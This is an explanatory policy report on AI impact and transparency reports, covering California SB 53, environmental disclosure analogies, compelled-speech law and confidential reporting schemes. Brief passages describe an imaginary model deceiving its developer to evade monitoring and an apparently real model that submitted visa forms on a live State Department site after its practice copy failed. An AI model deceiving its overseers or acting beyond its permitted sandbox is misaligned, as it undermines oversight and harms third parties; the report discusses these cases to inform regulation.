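# AI impact reports: what developers should disclose, and what governments can require, publish and recommend

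## What an AI impact report is

An AI impact report is a document in which a developer describes what its AI system can do, what harm the system could cause, and how the developer manages those risks and keeps the system contained. Some developers write these reports for a government office, some for the public, and many for both. Most recent laws on the subject concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude.

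*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes containment measures as largely a matter of information security, since they control who has access to the model. One such measure is guarding the servers that hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. For an agentic model, one that carries out tasks by itself, containment also means keeping the model within bounds. Deployment measures, such as blocking answers about nerve agents, reduce the harm that comes from people using the model.

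"AI impact report" is a general name for several related kinds of document, which legislators call transparency reports, model reports and risk assessments. No law, bill or published proposal seems to use the exact phrase. The closest wording is in a U.S. Senate bill from the 118th Congress (2023–2024). One section is headed "Transparency reports for high-impact artificial intelligence systems", and the next covers recommendations to federal agencies on managing the risks of those systems.

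The idea of an AI impact report is more common than the term. Some of the experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) wanted mandatory impact assessments that the public could read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists policies that governments could pass immediately to learn more about AI. One would require developers to report the risks of their frontier systems and what they are doing to reduce them, and such a report would be an AI impact report under another name.

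An AI impact report, as the term is used here, comes from the company that built the model. Two other kinds of document have similar names. A New York bill, summarised in PRIA's *New York A 9581*, would have businesses report every year to the state's labor department on how AI affects their hiring. An algorithmic impact assessment reviews how a particular use of an AI system may affect people, and the organisation that uses the system usually writes it. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* objects that the duty to write such assessments would fall on an enormous range of businesses outside the AI industry.

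Supporters say these reports serve several purposes. One is to inform outsiders, who know far less about the models than developers do. California's legislature justified its 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, partly by finding that voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), mainly argues that reports can produce evidence for later rules, since governments risk entrenching bad policies if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Publication also gives outsiders grounds to put pressure on a developer, and Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests that they save their loudest advocacy for when risks are high or the evidence of substantial risk is compelling. Finally, a law can make a company's promises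 enforceable, as SB 53 does by letting the state's attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own published commitments.

### Four documents and one imaginary release

Suppose a company named Northmoor releases a new model, Northmoor 5, on 1 June, and the company is big enough for California's law to apply to it in full.

Well before June, Northmoor has a frontier AI framework on its website. This standing document covers all of the company's frontier models and explains how Northmoor tests for dangerous capabilities, what result would count as crossing a threshold, what precautions follow, how it guards the weights and who inside the company makes sure this happens. Companies began to publish such protocols voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen pledged to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the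 evaluation group METR. California has since made the framework compulsory for large developers. Northmoor has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, such as dropping a test, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

By 1 June Northmoor also has to publish a report on Northmoor 5 alone. Under the state laws this is a transparency report, in which a large developer summarizes the results of the framework's risk assessments for the new model. Northmoor can put the information in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies already release with a model. Customers, researchers and journalists can read the transparency report. The European counterpart, the model report, goes to the European AI Office before the model reaches the market.

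A report tied to a release date can miss risks from how the developer uses the model before release. Northmoor's engineers may have been using the model since February to write code and run experiments, and a model that helps to build its successors could cause harm months before any customer uses it. A company-wide risk report can cover that period, because it describes the current level of risk from everything the developer is doing, including its work with unreleased models, and includes the evidence that counts against the company. Redwood Research expects that a developer would have to redact such a report before releasing it, and would like the company to follow a public policy on what it may remove. A risk report differs from a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can write an honest risk report even if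 it cannot honestly make that argument.

How often Northmoor should write a report is open to debate. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends depth in proportion to the change since the last report. In a quarter with few changes, Northmoor could largely reaffirm its earlier findings and update figures such as the numbers of people with access and security incidents. A big jump in capability would call for much more, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model or its safeguards fail. The paper also recommends putting full test methods in a technical annex, so that auditors can check them and other developers can repeat the tests. California more narrowly requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months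 or on another reasonable schedule they set.

Suppose that on 10 September Northmoor's staff discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is a critical safety incident under SB 53, so Northmoor has 15 days to send an incident report to the Office of Emergency Services. This short report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether internal use of the model was involved. Northmoor can amend it as it learns more. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police.

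Real incidents are often less clear-cut than this, and many fall below the legal threshold. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model was deceiving its developer, so California's 15-day duty probably would not have applied, even though a government might want to know about such an incident.

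In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a single report will not satisfy every reader, because investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers are making different decisions. Both have a professional interest in the matter, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. But Northmoor's need for four documents instead of one supports their argument. An emergency official needs a few facts quickly, while a researcher checking a test result needs the prompts and the scoring rules, which may run to hundreds of pages.

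### Who has to report, and on what risks

California's law applies to a developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to perform that many. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold.

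Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must write the framework, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and send in the summaries on internal use. A smaller company over the computing threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A laboratory with billions from investors and little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models and still have only a smaller company's duties.

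Computing power is an indirect measure of danger, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But a numerical threshold is practical. When California's Department of Technology reviews these definitions each year, it has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that judgment is, and whether an outsider could verify it. A count of operations does fairly well on all three criteria, while a test of dangerousness would do worse because nobody can run it until the model exists.

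The risks are narrower than the word "impact" suggests. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a real and predictable danger that a frontier model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also have one of these causes:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
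- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

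The definition leaves out many things people worry about, including job losses, discrimination and electricity use. It also excludes a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, because no single incident reaches the threshold. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the cyberattack clause does not seem to apply, because the model acted under human oversight. A developer can therefore meet all its duties on catastrophic risk without telling the public about any of these.

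### What governments can do with the reports

Governments can require a company to write an impact report, have the report published, and recommend or set standards for how companies manage risk. Governments combine these powers in different ways.

The United States government had required very little disclosure by the autumn of 2026. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters article from September, found no single federal law aimed at frontier developers and no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour publicly before it causes concrete harm. After the visa episode, a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for this. The declaration carries political weight, but it is not a statute with deadlines and penalties.

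A government can require a report without making it public. In California, developers must publish the framework and the transparency report on their websites, but may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They generally have to describe and justify what they removed, and must keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, on the ground that their contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Each year from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised and aggregated account of the incident reports.

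Recommendations can go to companies or to lawmakers. Shortly after the White House task force first met in October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies published incident-handling practices that Hoefer describes as voluntary. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature. The statute covers only recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and gives the department no mandate to recommend better safeguards. The California Governor's Office (2025) described the power more broadly, as one to recommend "appropriate updates to the law".

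Setting standards goes further, because companies have to meet them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a section on rulemaking authority, and ARI (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require every covered developer's published framework to meet minimum federal standards. SB 53 does neither. A large developer must explain how it approaches ten listed topics and then do what it wrote, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer decides how strict its thresholds and precautions will be, so a company with a demanding framework takes on more legal risk than a company with a vague one. The duty to publish and justify changes may discourage developers from weakening a framework later, but it does little about a framework that was weak from the start.

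## Environmental statements, pollution registers and algorithmic impact assessments

Long before anyone proposed reports on AI, American environmental law required people to describe harm without limiting how much they could cause. There are decades of evidence on two of these requirements. Federal agencies must write a long analysis before they approve a major project, and factories must report the amounts of toxic chemicals they release each year.

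### Environmental impact statements

The U.S. Congress created the environmental impact statement in the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA, last amended in 2025). No earlier federal statute had used the approach, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Federal agencies must issue the statements, including for private projects that need a federal permit or federal money. If a company wants to build a railway across public land, the agency that would approve it must issue the statement. The agency may let the company draft it, but must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for the contents. California's frontier law does not require any official to do a comparable job.

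Section 102 of the act requires the statement to cover five things:

- the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed action;
- any foreseeable harm that the agency cannot avoid if it goes ahead;
- a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, including the harm that would come from doing nothing;
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
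- any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

AI laws mostly do not require developers to consider alternatives. A developer that publishes a transparency report in California, for example, does not have to compare releasing its model with delaying the release or limiting it to fewer people.

The agency writes the statement before it decides. If it does not expect a significant effect, or does not know whether there will be one, it can start with a shorter environmental assessment of up to 75 pages. Some actions need neither document. Legal Planet's *The 2023 NEPA Amendments* (2024) lists the exemptions, which include categories of action that agencies have already excluded and decisions in which the agency has no authority to consider the environment. For a full statement, the agency has to consult other federal agencies with relevant expertise and invite public comment on the alternatives,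 the effects and any useful studies. The statement then goes to the president, the Council on Environmental Quality (the White House office that oversees the act) and the public.

An agency that has done all this may still choose the most harmful option, because the act prohibits only uninformed decisions. The Supreme Court settled this in 1989 in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a dispute over a ski resort in Washington State. It held that the Forest Service had to discuss how it might reduce the harm to the area's deer and air quality, but did not need a finished plan for doing so.

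The process is slow. The Council on Environmental Quality reviewed 1,276 statements completed between 2010 and 2018 and found that they took an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5. A quarter took more than six years. These figures run from the agency's first formal notice to its final decision, so they include delays from funding problems and design changes as well as time spent on the analysis. Costs are less certain because most agencies do not record them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy had paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement. The office also cited an estimate that fewer than 1% of the actions covered by the act need a full statement.

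Lawsuits help explain why these statements are so long. Opponents of a project can ask a court to find the statement inadequate, so agencies have reason to include everything a judge might later look for. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer much more to agencies, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah whose statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. Congress had already limited most statements in 2023 to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, excluding citations and appendices. It also gave agencies two years to finish, although they can extend the deadline, and a project's sponsor can go to court if they miss it.

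Evidence that the statements change decisions is much weaker than evidence of what they cost. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies described the benefits mostly in words rather than numbers. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that much of the statements' influence comes from agencies trying to avoid writing them. An agency can add protections to a project until it no longer expects a significant environmental effect, and then it needs only the shorter assessment. This incentive exists because the duty to write a full statement depends on expected harm. The AI laws that use a computing threshold do not create it, because making a model safer does not reduce the paperwork if training uses the same amount of computing. But under these laws developers also cannot avoid the paperwork by underestimating the harm, as agencies can.

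### The Toxics Release Inventory

The second environmental duty is to report pollution that has already happened. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required American factories to report annually how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The rule covers plants in certain industries that have at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting rule doesn't cap releases, so a plant can double its pollution and still comply if it reports the increase accurately.

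The first figures came out in June 1989, and investors seem to have learned from them. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than other firms in their industries. Between 1988 and 1999, manufacturers' reported releases of the chemicals that were on the list for the whole period fell by nearly half.

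Researchers still disagree about how much of that fall came from disclosure. Every plant above the threshold began reporting at the same time, and nobody had collected comparable figures before, so researchers have neither a control group nor an earlier trend. Other policies were also pushing emissions down. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency ran a voluntary programme that asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995.

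Some of the reported decline may also not be real. Plants usually estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and can lower the reported total by changing how they estimate. De Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). For lead and nitric acid, two of the chemicals they examined, the monitors did not show the large drops that plants had reported. Lori Bennear identified another problem in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008). A plant that falls just below the reporting threshold disappears from the inventory, so its releases appear to have fallen to zero. In Massachusetts, this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline.

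The inventory is still the main evidence that publication by itself changes conduct. The share price studies support this claim better than the national total does, because they compare companies with one another, and a law that affected a whole industry equally cannot explain differences between its companies. But the result may not carry over to AI. A pound of benzene means the same thing at every plant, so a newspaper can rank the worst polluters in its state. AI developers choose many of their own tests and thresholds, so differences between two developers' reports may reflect the tests more than the models.

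### From the environment to algorithms

The first proposals to apply the idea to algorithms were modeled more on the environmental statement than on the inventory. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), Andrew Selbst, a law professor, proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for police departments. Before buying software to predict crime, a department would have to study how the software might affect racial groups differently, compare the alternatives and take public comments. As under NEPA, the department could still buy the software whatever the study found.

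Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 article that reappeared online in 2026, recommended that companies themselves adopt "human impact statements", codes of conduct and protection for whistleblowers. It addressed companies because Katyal thought that legislators were too reluctant to act and that companies knew far more than the public about their own systems.

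Governments later wrote several versions into policy. Since 2019, Canada's federal government has required its departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and more human involvement in decisions. Departments publish the results. Canada's requirement goes further than NEPA because the findings determine which precautions the department must take.

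Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk uses by public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that judge creditworthiness or set the terms of life and health insurance. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) summarises the assessment's contents as the affected groups, the risks of harm, human oversight and risk management. The organisation using the system makes the assessment before deployment, updates it as needed and notifies a national regulator of the results. The developer of the underlying model has no duty under this article.

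Colorado was the first American state to pass such a law for private business, but it has since abandoned the law's main idea. Its 2024 act would have required companies to assess "high-risk" AI systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from a privacy group, Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite reservations, and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original was due to take effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the new law drops the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the remaining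 duties mostly concern transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. They begin on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them.

### What people need in order to write an assessment

A government that requires an assessment also has to decide what goes on the form. The 38 assessment methods published by 2021 varied widely in topic and format. Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs tried to design a better template with the people who would fill it in. They began with two compliance experts, then held half-hour sessions with 14 AI practitioners (mostly researchers, with some engineers, managers and designers) and six compliance experts. They revised the template after each batch of sessions and stopped at the fifth version because no new problems were appearing.

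This work produced four requirements for a template. It should contain the minimum information that the main rules and standards call for, cover every component of the system and its wider social effects, fit many kinds of AI use, and make sense to people in different jobs. The final version starts with a short description of the intended use, divided into purpose, technical capability, domain, user and the people affected. It then covers risks, mitigations, benefits and governance. Practitioners had found it hard to think about effects on anyone beyond the direct users, so the template sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from people's interactions with it and those to society.

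The team tested the template on a real product, an AI app for work meetings. Two people who helped build the app answered 32 prompts, and the researchers turned the answers into a report. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared it with a second report in a more conventional layout. They rated the template-based report as more complete and broader in scope, but found both easy to use. It scored lowest for completeness on the EU AI Act. Six participants wanted software to help fill in the report, and both groups wanted experts to check it. Several would have used the template earlier, while still designing a system.

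This evidence is modest. The two reports had nearly the same content, apart from the benefits section and some rearrangement, so the ratings mostly measure the layout. All the practitioners worked at one company. The paper describes the eight in the final test as new to the project, yet their published ages, fields and job titles match those of the first eight co-designers almost line by line. The study did not examine whether writing a report led anyone to change a product. It does show that even specialists want help imagining who a system might hurt, which is harder to do for a model with millions of uses.

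### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that impact assessments suit older AI systems but fail for frontier models. He accepts that an assessment makes sense for a bank that trains a simple model on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay. The loan records may well reflect discrimination, since until 1974 an American lender could refuse a woman a loan if she had no male co-signer. The bank also knows exactly what the system is for, and one more review is a small burden for a regulated business that is about to spend a lot of time and money on the system.

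In Ball's main case study, the owner of a small dental practice tries a general-purpose model on invoices and routine forms. Within 15 seconds, the model designs a system that could cut the office's paperwork time by 80%. Over the next 45 seconds, without being asked, it uses the patient records to predict each customer's future dental needs and builds a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11 to 14%. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the owner must then consider whether any of this could significantly affect the cost or terms of care for a protected group. It probably could, so the owner must write an impact assessment.

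The assessment has to set out the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits, but the dentist barely knows what the model can do and can't learn by using it until the assessment is done. The dentist could ask the model to write the document, but that means trusting it with a legal task, and the document might affect patients enough to need its own assessment. Ball expects larger companies to centralise decisions about AI, forbid employees to experiment, monitor their computers and stick to an outdated plan to avoid new paperwork. Fewer businesses would then benefit from the technology. Ball proposed exempting general-purpose models altogether and limiting the laws to intentional discrimination.

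The dentist is a less convincing example than it first appears. A commenter on the essay thought it would be irresponsible to reorganise a business around a system its owner does not understand, with or without an assessment law. The pricing model also closely resembles the bank's loan model, because it uses personal records to predict something about each customer and sets terms accordingly. By Ball's own reasoning, the pricing model might deserve a review, while the invoices probably would not. Colorado's act also exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from writing assessments, but not if they trained the system on their own data. The dentist might therefore have lost the exemption for the pricing model and kept it for the paperwork.

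Ball is right that nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model, but a report on dangerous capabilities does not require such a list. Northmoor, the imaginary developer, can test once, before release, whether its new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. It has the staff and computing power to do so, and the result does not depend on how any dentist uses the model. The duty would fall on a handful of companies instead of hundreds of thousands. Ball seems to accept some version of this distinction, having later drafted a federal statute with disclosure duties for the largest developers.

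A report on capabilities still contains some forecasting about a few severe harms. A model can turn out to be more capable than its tests suggested once users connect it to new tools or train it further, and the risk also depends on who has access and how well the safeguards hold. In the United States, a legal duty to publish forecasts can face constitutional challenges.

### When a compulsory report counts as compelled speech

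The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to compulsory disclosure:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
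- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Lawyers call this the *Central Hudson* test.
- The most lenient test, from a case called *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They need only a reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and must not be unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

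A legislature therefore wants its reports to count as factual commercial speech. California's 2022 law on social media failed to do this. It required large platforms to tell the state attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The state later added drug distribution to the list. Platforms also had to give detailed statistics on the posts they had flagged in each category. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

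X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in September 2024. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) held that the reports were not advertisements and that the companies had no economic motive for writing them. California had called the law a mere transparency measure, and Smith replied that "the relevant question here is: transparency into what?" He reasoned that a platform's existing rules might be commercial speech, but its opinions on what counts as racism or misinformation were not.

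The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the state did not argue that its law could survive it. The court thought customers would still learn something useful if a platform disclosed whether it moderated a category without having to define it, or published a sample of removed posts without explaining each removal. It did not say that a law requiring only those disclosures would be lawful, and it left undecided whether California could make platforms hand over their terms of service and describe how they enforce them.

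A ruling from the previous month, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned reports that more closely resemble AI impact reports. The same appeals court blocked a California law requiring companies to report on how their online services might expose children to harmful content and how they would reduce that risk. A commentary from the think tank AEI quotes the court's objection that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". The court applied the First Amendment even though the reports would go to the attorney general on request and would not be made public. A law that requires companies to assess risk may therefore be struck down even if it keeps their reports confidential.

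California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces a more important passage, in which Bernal reasons that consumers are entitled to consider the disclosed information when they choose a model, so the summaries are likely to be commercial speech.

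California's victory was only partial. Bernal used the intermediate test instead of the lenient one because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. Bernal thought it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary, and xAI might still win as the case developed. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some lawyers fear a broad ruling could undo existing and future disclosure laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed in July in support of transparency, arguing that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

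Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about products and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. An AI impact report contains both facts and judgments. A model's score of 60 out of 100 on test questions about dangerous viruses is a fact, but a statement that releasing the model creates an acceptable risk of catastrophe is an opinion, and a company could argue that the state has no right to demand it. Biological weapons are a less partisan subject than hate speech, which should help a state defend such a law. But courts in the same region have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risks from AI.

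## Reporting to government first: the responsible-reporting proposal and the 2024 Commerce rule

Some of what a developer knows about its model would be dangerous to publish. If testers find that a model can explain how to make a pandemic virus, a full account of their tests could help someone make one. The developer can instead give officials the details in confidence, as developers do in Europe, and tell the public less. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out how such a system might work. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, a company that would have to report, and two of the nine co-authors worked there.

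### Who would receive what

Under the proposal, government would receive everything. Other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society, would receive only the information on risks and safeguards. The paper's appendices give examples for cybersecurity and biosecurity, some of which appear here:

| Category | Recipients | Cybersecurity examples | Biosecurity examples |
|---|---|---|---|
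| Development and deployment | Government only | Training data and hardware; data centre locations; known flaws in the software used to build the model | Biology papers and data used in training; skill at designing experiments; intended users |
| Risks and harms | Government, participating developers, independent experts | Thefts or leaks of model weights; evidence that the model can write malware, break cryptography or copy itself | Evidence that the model can explain how to obtain or make a pandemic pathogen; violations of the usage rules |
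| Mitigations | Government, participating developers, independent experts | Encryption, access controls and staff screening | Papers left out of the training data; identity checks on customers who want risky capabilities |

The development category also covers planned training runs, including their computing power and methods. The risk category includes near misses as well as accidents. Mitigations include organisational risk management, meaning how a company screens its staff and customers, audits itself and reviews its decisions. The company would also report when these procedures failed or when it had not adopted them.

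Kolt and colleagues sort the information more by its commercial value than by its danger. In the biosecurity example, a developer would tell only officials how well a model designs experiments in general, but would also tell rival companies whether it can help someone make a pathogen. A rival with a similar model needs that warning, but each extra recipient increases the risk that the details will leak. They acknowledge this risk and suggest that a developer might share its most dangerous findings with only some of the government bodies involved. They also admit that the categories overlap. For example, a new method for making a model follow its developer's intentions is both a safeguard and a trade secret.

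### After the report arrives

Suppose Northmoor, the imaginary developer, tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into the software that controls water treatment plants. Northmoor sends the result to a government office, whose staff can respond in four ways. They can consult government experts on national security or public health. They can ask Northmoor for more information, perhaps about its design decisions or internal procedures. They can request further tests or run their own, with help from independent auditors. They can also recommend changes to regulatory standards, such as a different computing threshold.

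Meanwhile, other developers check whether their own models can do the same thing and update their safeguards. Independent experts advise the companies and the officials.

None of the four responses stops Northmoor from releasing the model. Kolt and colleagues want the receiving office to have the legal authority to act on what it learns, but they do not specify what it could forbid or when a report should be due. A deadline counted in days before release is easy to understand, but would let Northmoor wait months to report if it planned an autumn release. A deadline triggered by a dangerous capability would bring the warning sooner, but officials would first have to define the capability.

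### Why a developer might take part

The proposal relies partly on reciprocity, since only developers that contribute reports would receive information from others. A new company that joined would learn about risks its competitors had already found. But the rule would also withhold these warnings from companies that stayed out, which may include those that most need them.

To give developers some protection, their trade secrets would go only to officials. Rivals could receive embarrassing reports without the company's name, although the details of a test might reveal who ran it. In a voluntary scheme, companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they reported in good faith.

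Kolt and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their proposal. A company may not want to report unless its competitors do too, since a report could damage its reputation or give someone grounds to sue. It may also lack the resources to collect the information, and its report may be wrong or incomplete. The most awkward problem is that a duty to disclose test results could discourage thorough testing, because a company cannot report dangers it has not tested for.

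The responsible-reporting proposal suggests that a law could shield companies from liability arising from their reports and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Legal protection would help with lawsuits, but companies would still have an incentive to test lightly if a bad result also brought delays and more questions from officials. To counter that incentive, officials would probably need the power to order particular tests as well as request them.

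### What officials cannot find out for themselves

The main argument for a reporting duty is that developers know things about their systems that officials cannot learn in any other way. Officials can test a model that is already on sale, but not one that exists only on a company's servers. They also have no reliable way to discover a planned training run, a near-accident or an attempt to steal the weights. Without this knowledge, they cannot tell whether a new rule is needed or what it should cover. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products.

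The proposal cites early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, as an example of what happens without such access. This example is less convincing, because OpenAI had publicly described GPT-3, a large general-purpose model, in 2020, the year before the European Commission proposed the act. The drafters could have read about these models without a confidential report. The argument is much stronger for unreleased models and security failures, which companies can keep secret.

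Information also does little good if nobody in government can understand it. Kolt and colleagues say that the receiving office needs tight security, technical expertise, independence, and the resources and authority to respond. They say governments will have to develop this new capacity, which will take significant time and talent. They suggest sending cybersecurity and biosecurity reports to agencies that already specialise in them. Poor security could do real harm, because the office would hold the most dangerous findings of several companies in one place.

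Bullock (2024), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, replies to part of this worry in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, arguing that officials need experience to work out what to collect and what it means, and that they gain it by collecting reports. This is plausible for routine test results, which staff can learn to read over several quarters, but less reassuring about an emergency in the first year. The lack of staff is a good reason to fund the office and begin with a few companies, but the information is still necessary.

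### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The United States nearly created such a system. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent selected companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed requiring regular reports.

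The rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have required an American company to email the bureau every quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster that could perform that many operations in under 12 days at its theoretical top speed. A separate survey would have covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10^23 operations.

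The bureau would then send the company questions on four topics:

- its current and planned training, and how it protects that work from attack;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they are secured;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done about them;
- anything else that bears on the model's safety or reliability, or on national security.

The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 to complete an incomplete answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions. The bureau wanted test results on whether a model could copy itself, influence events, find and exploit software flaws, or help people without state backing obtain biological weapons. The list was a minimum, which gave the bureau wide freedom to ask about new dangers. Bullock notes that a company that refused could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

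The rule would have given officials a much earlier warning than California's transparency report, which is due when a developer releases a model. If Northmoor had planned to start training on 1 September, it would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, before the model existed. The rule also provided for more secrecy than the proposal from Kolt and colleagues. Federal law would have kept the answers confidential unless the president found that secrecy harmed the national defence, and the rule gave no role to other developers or independent experts.

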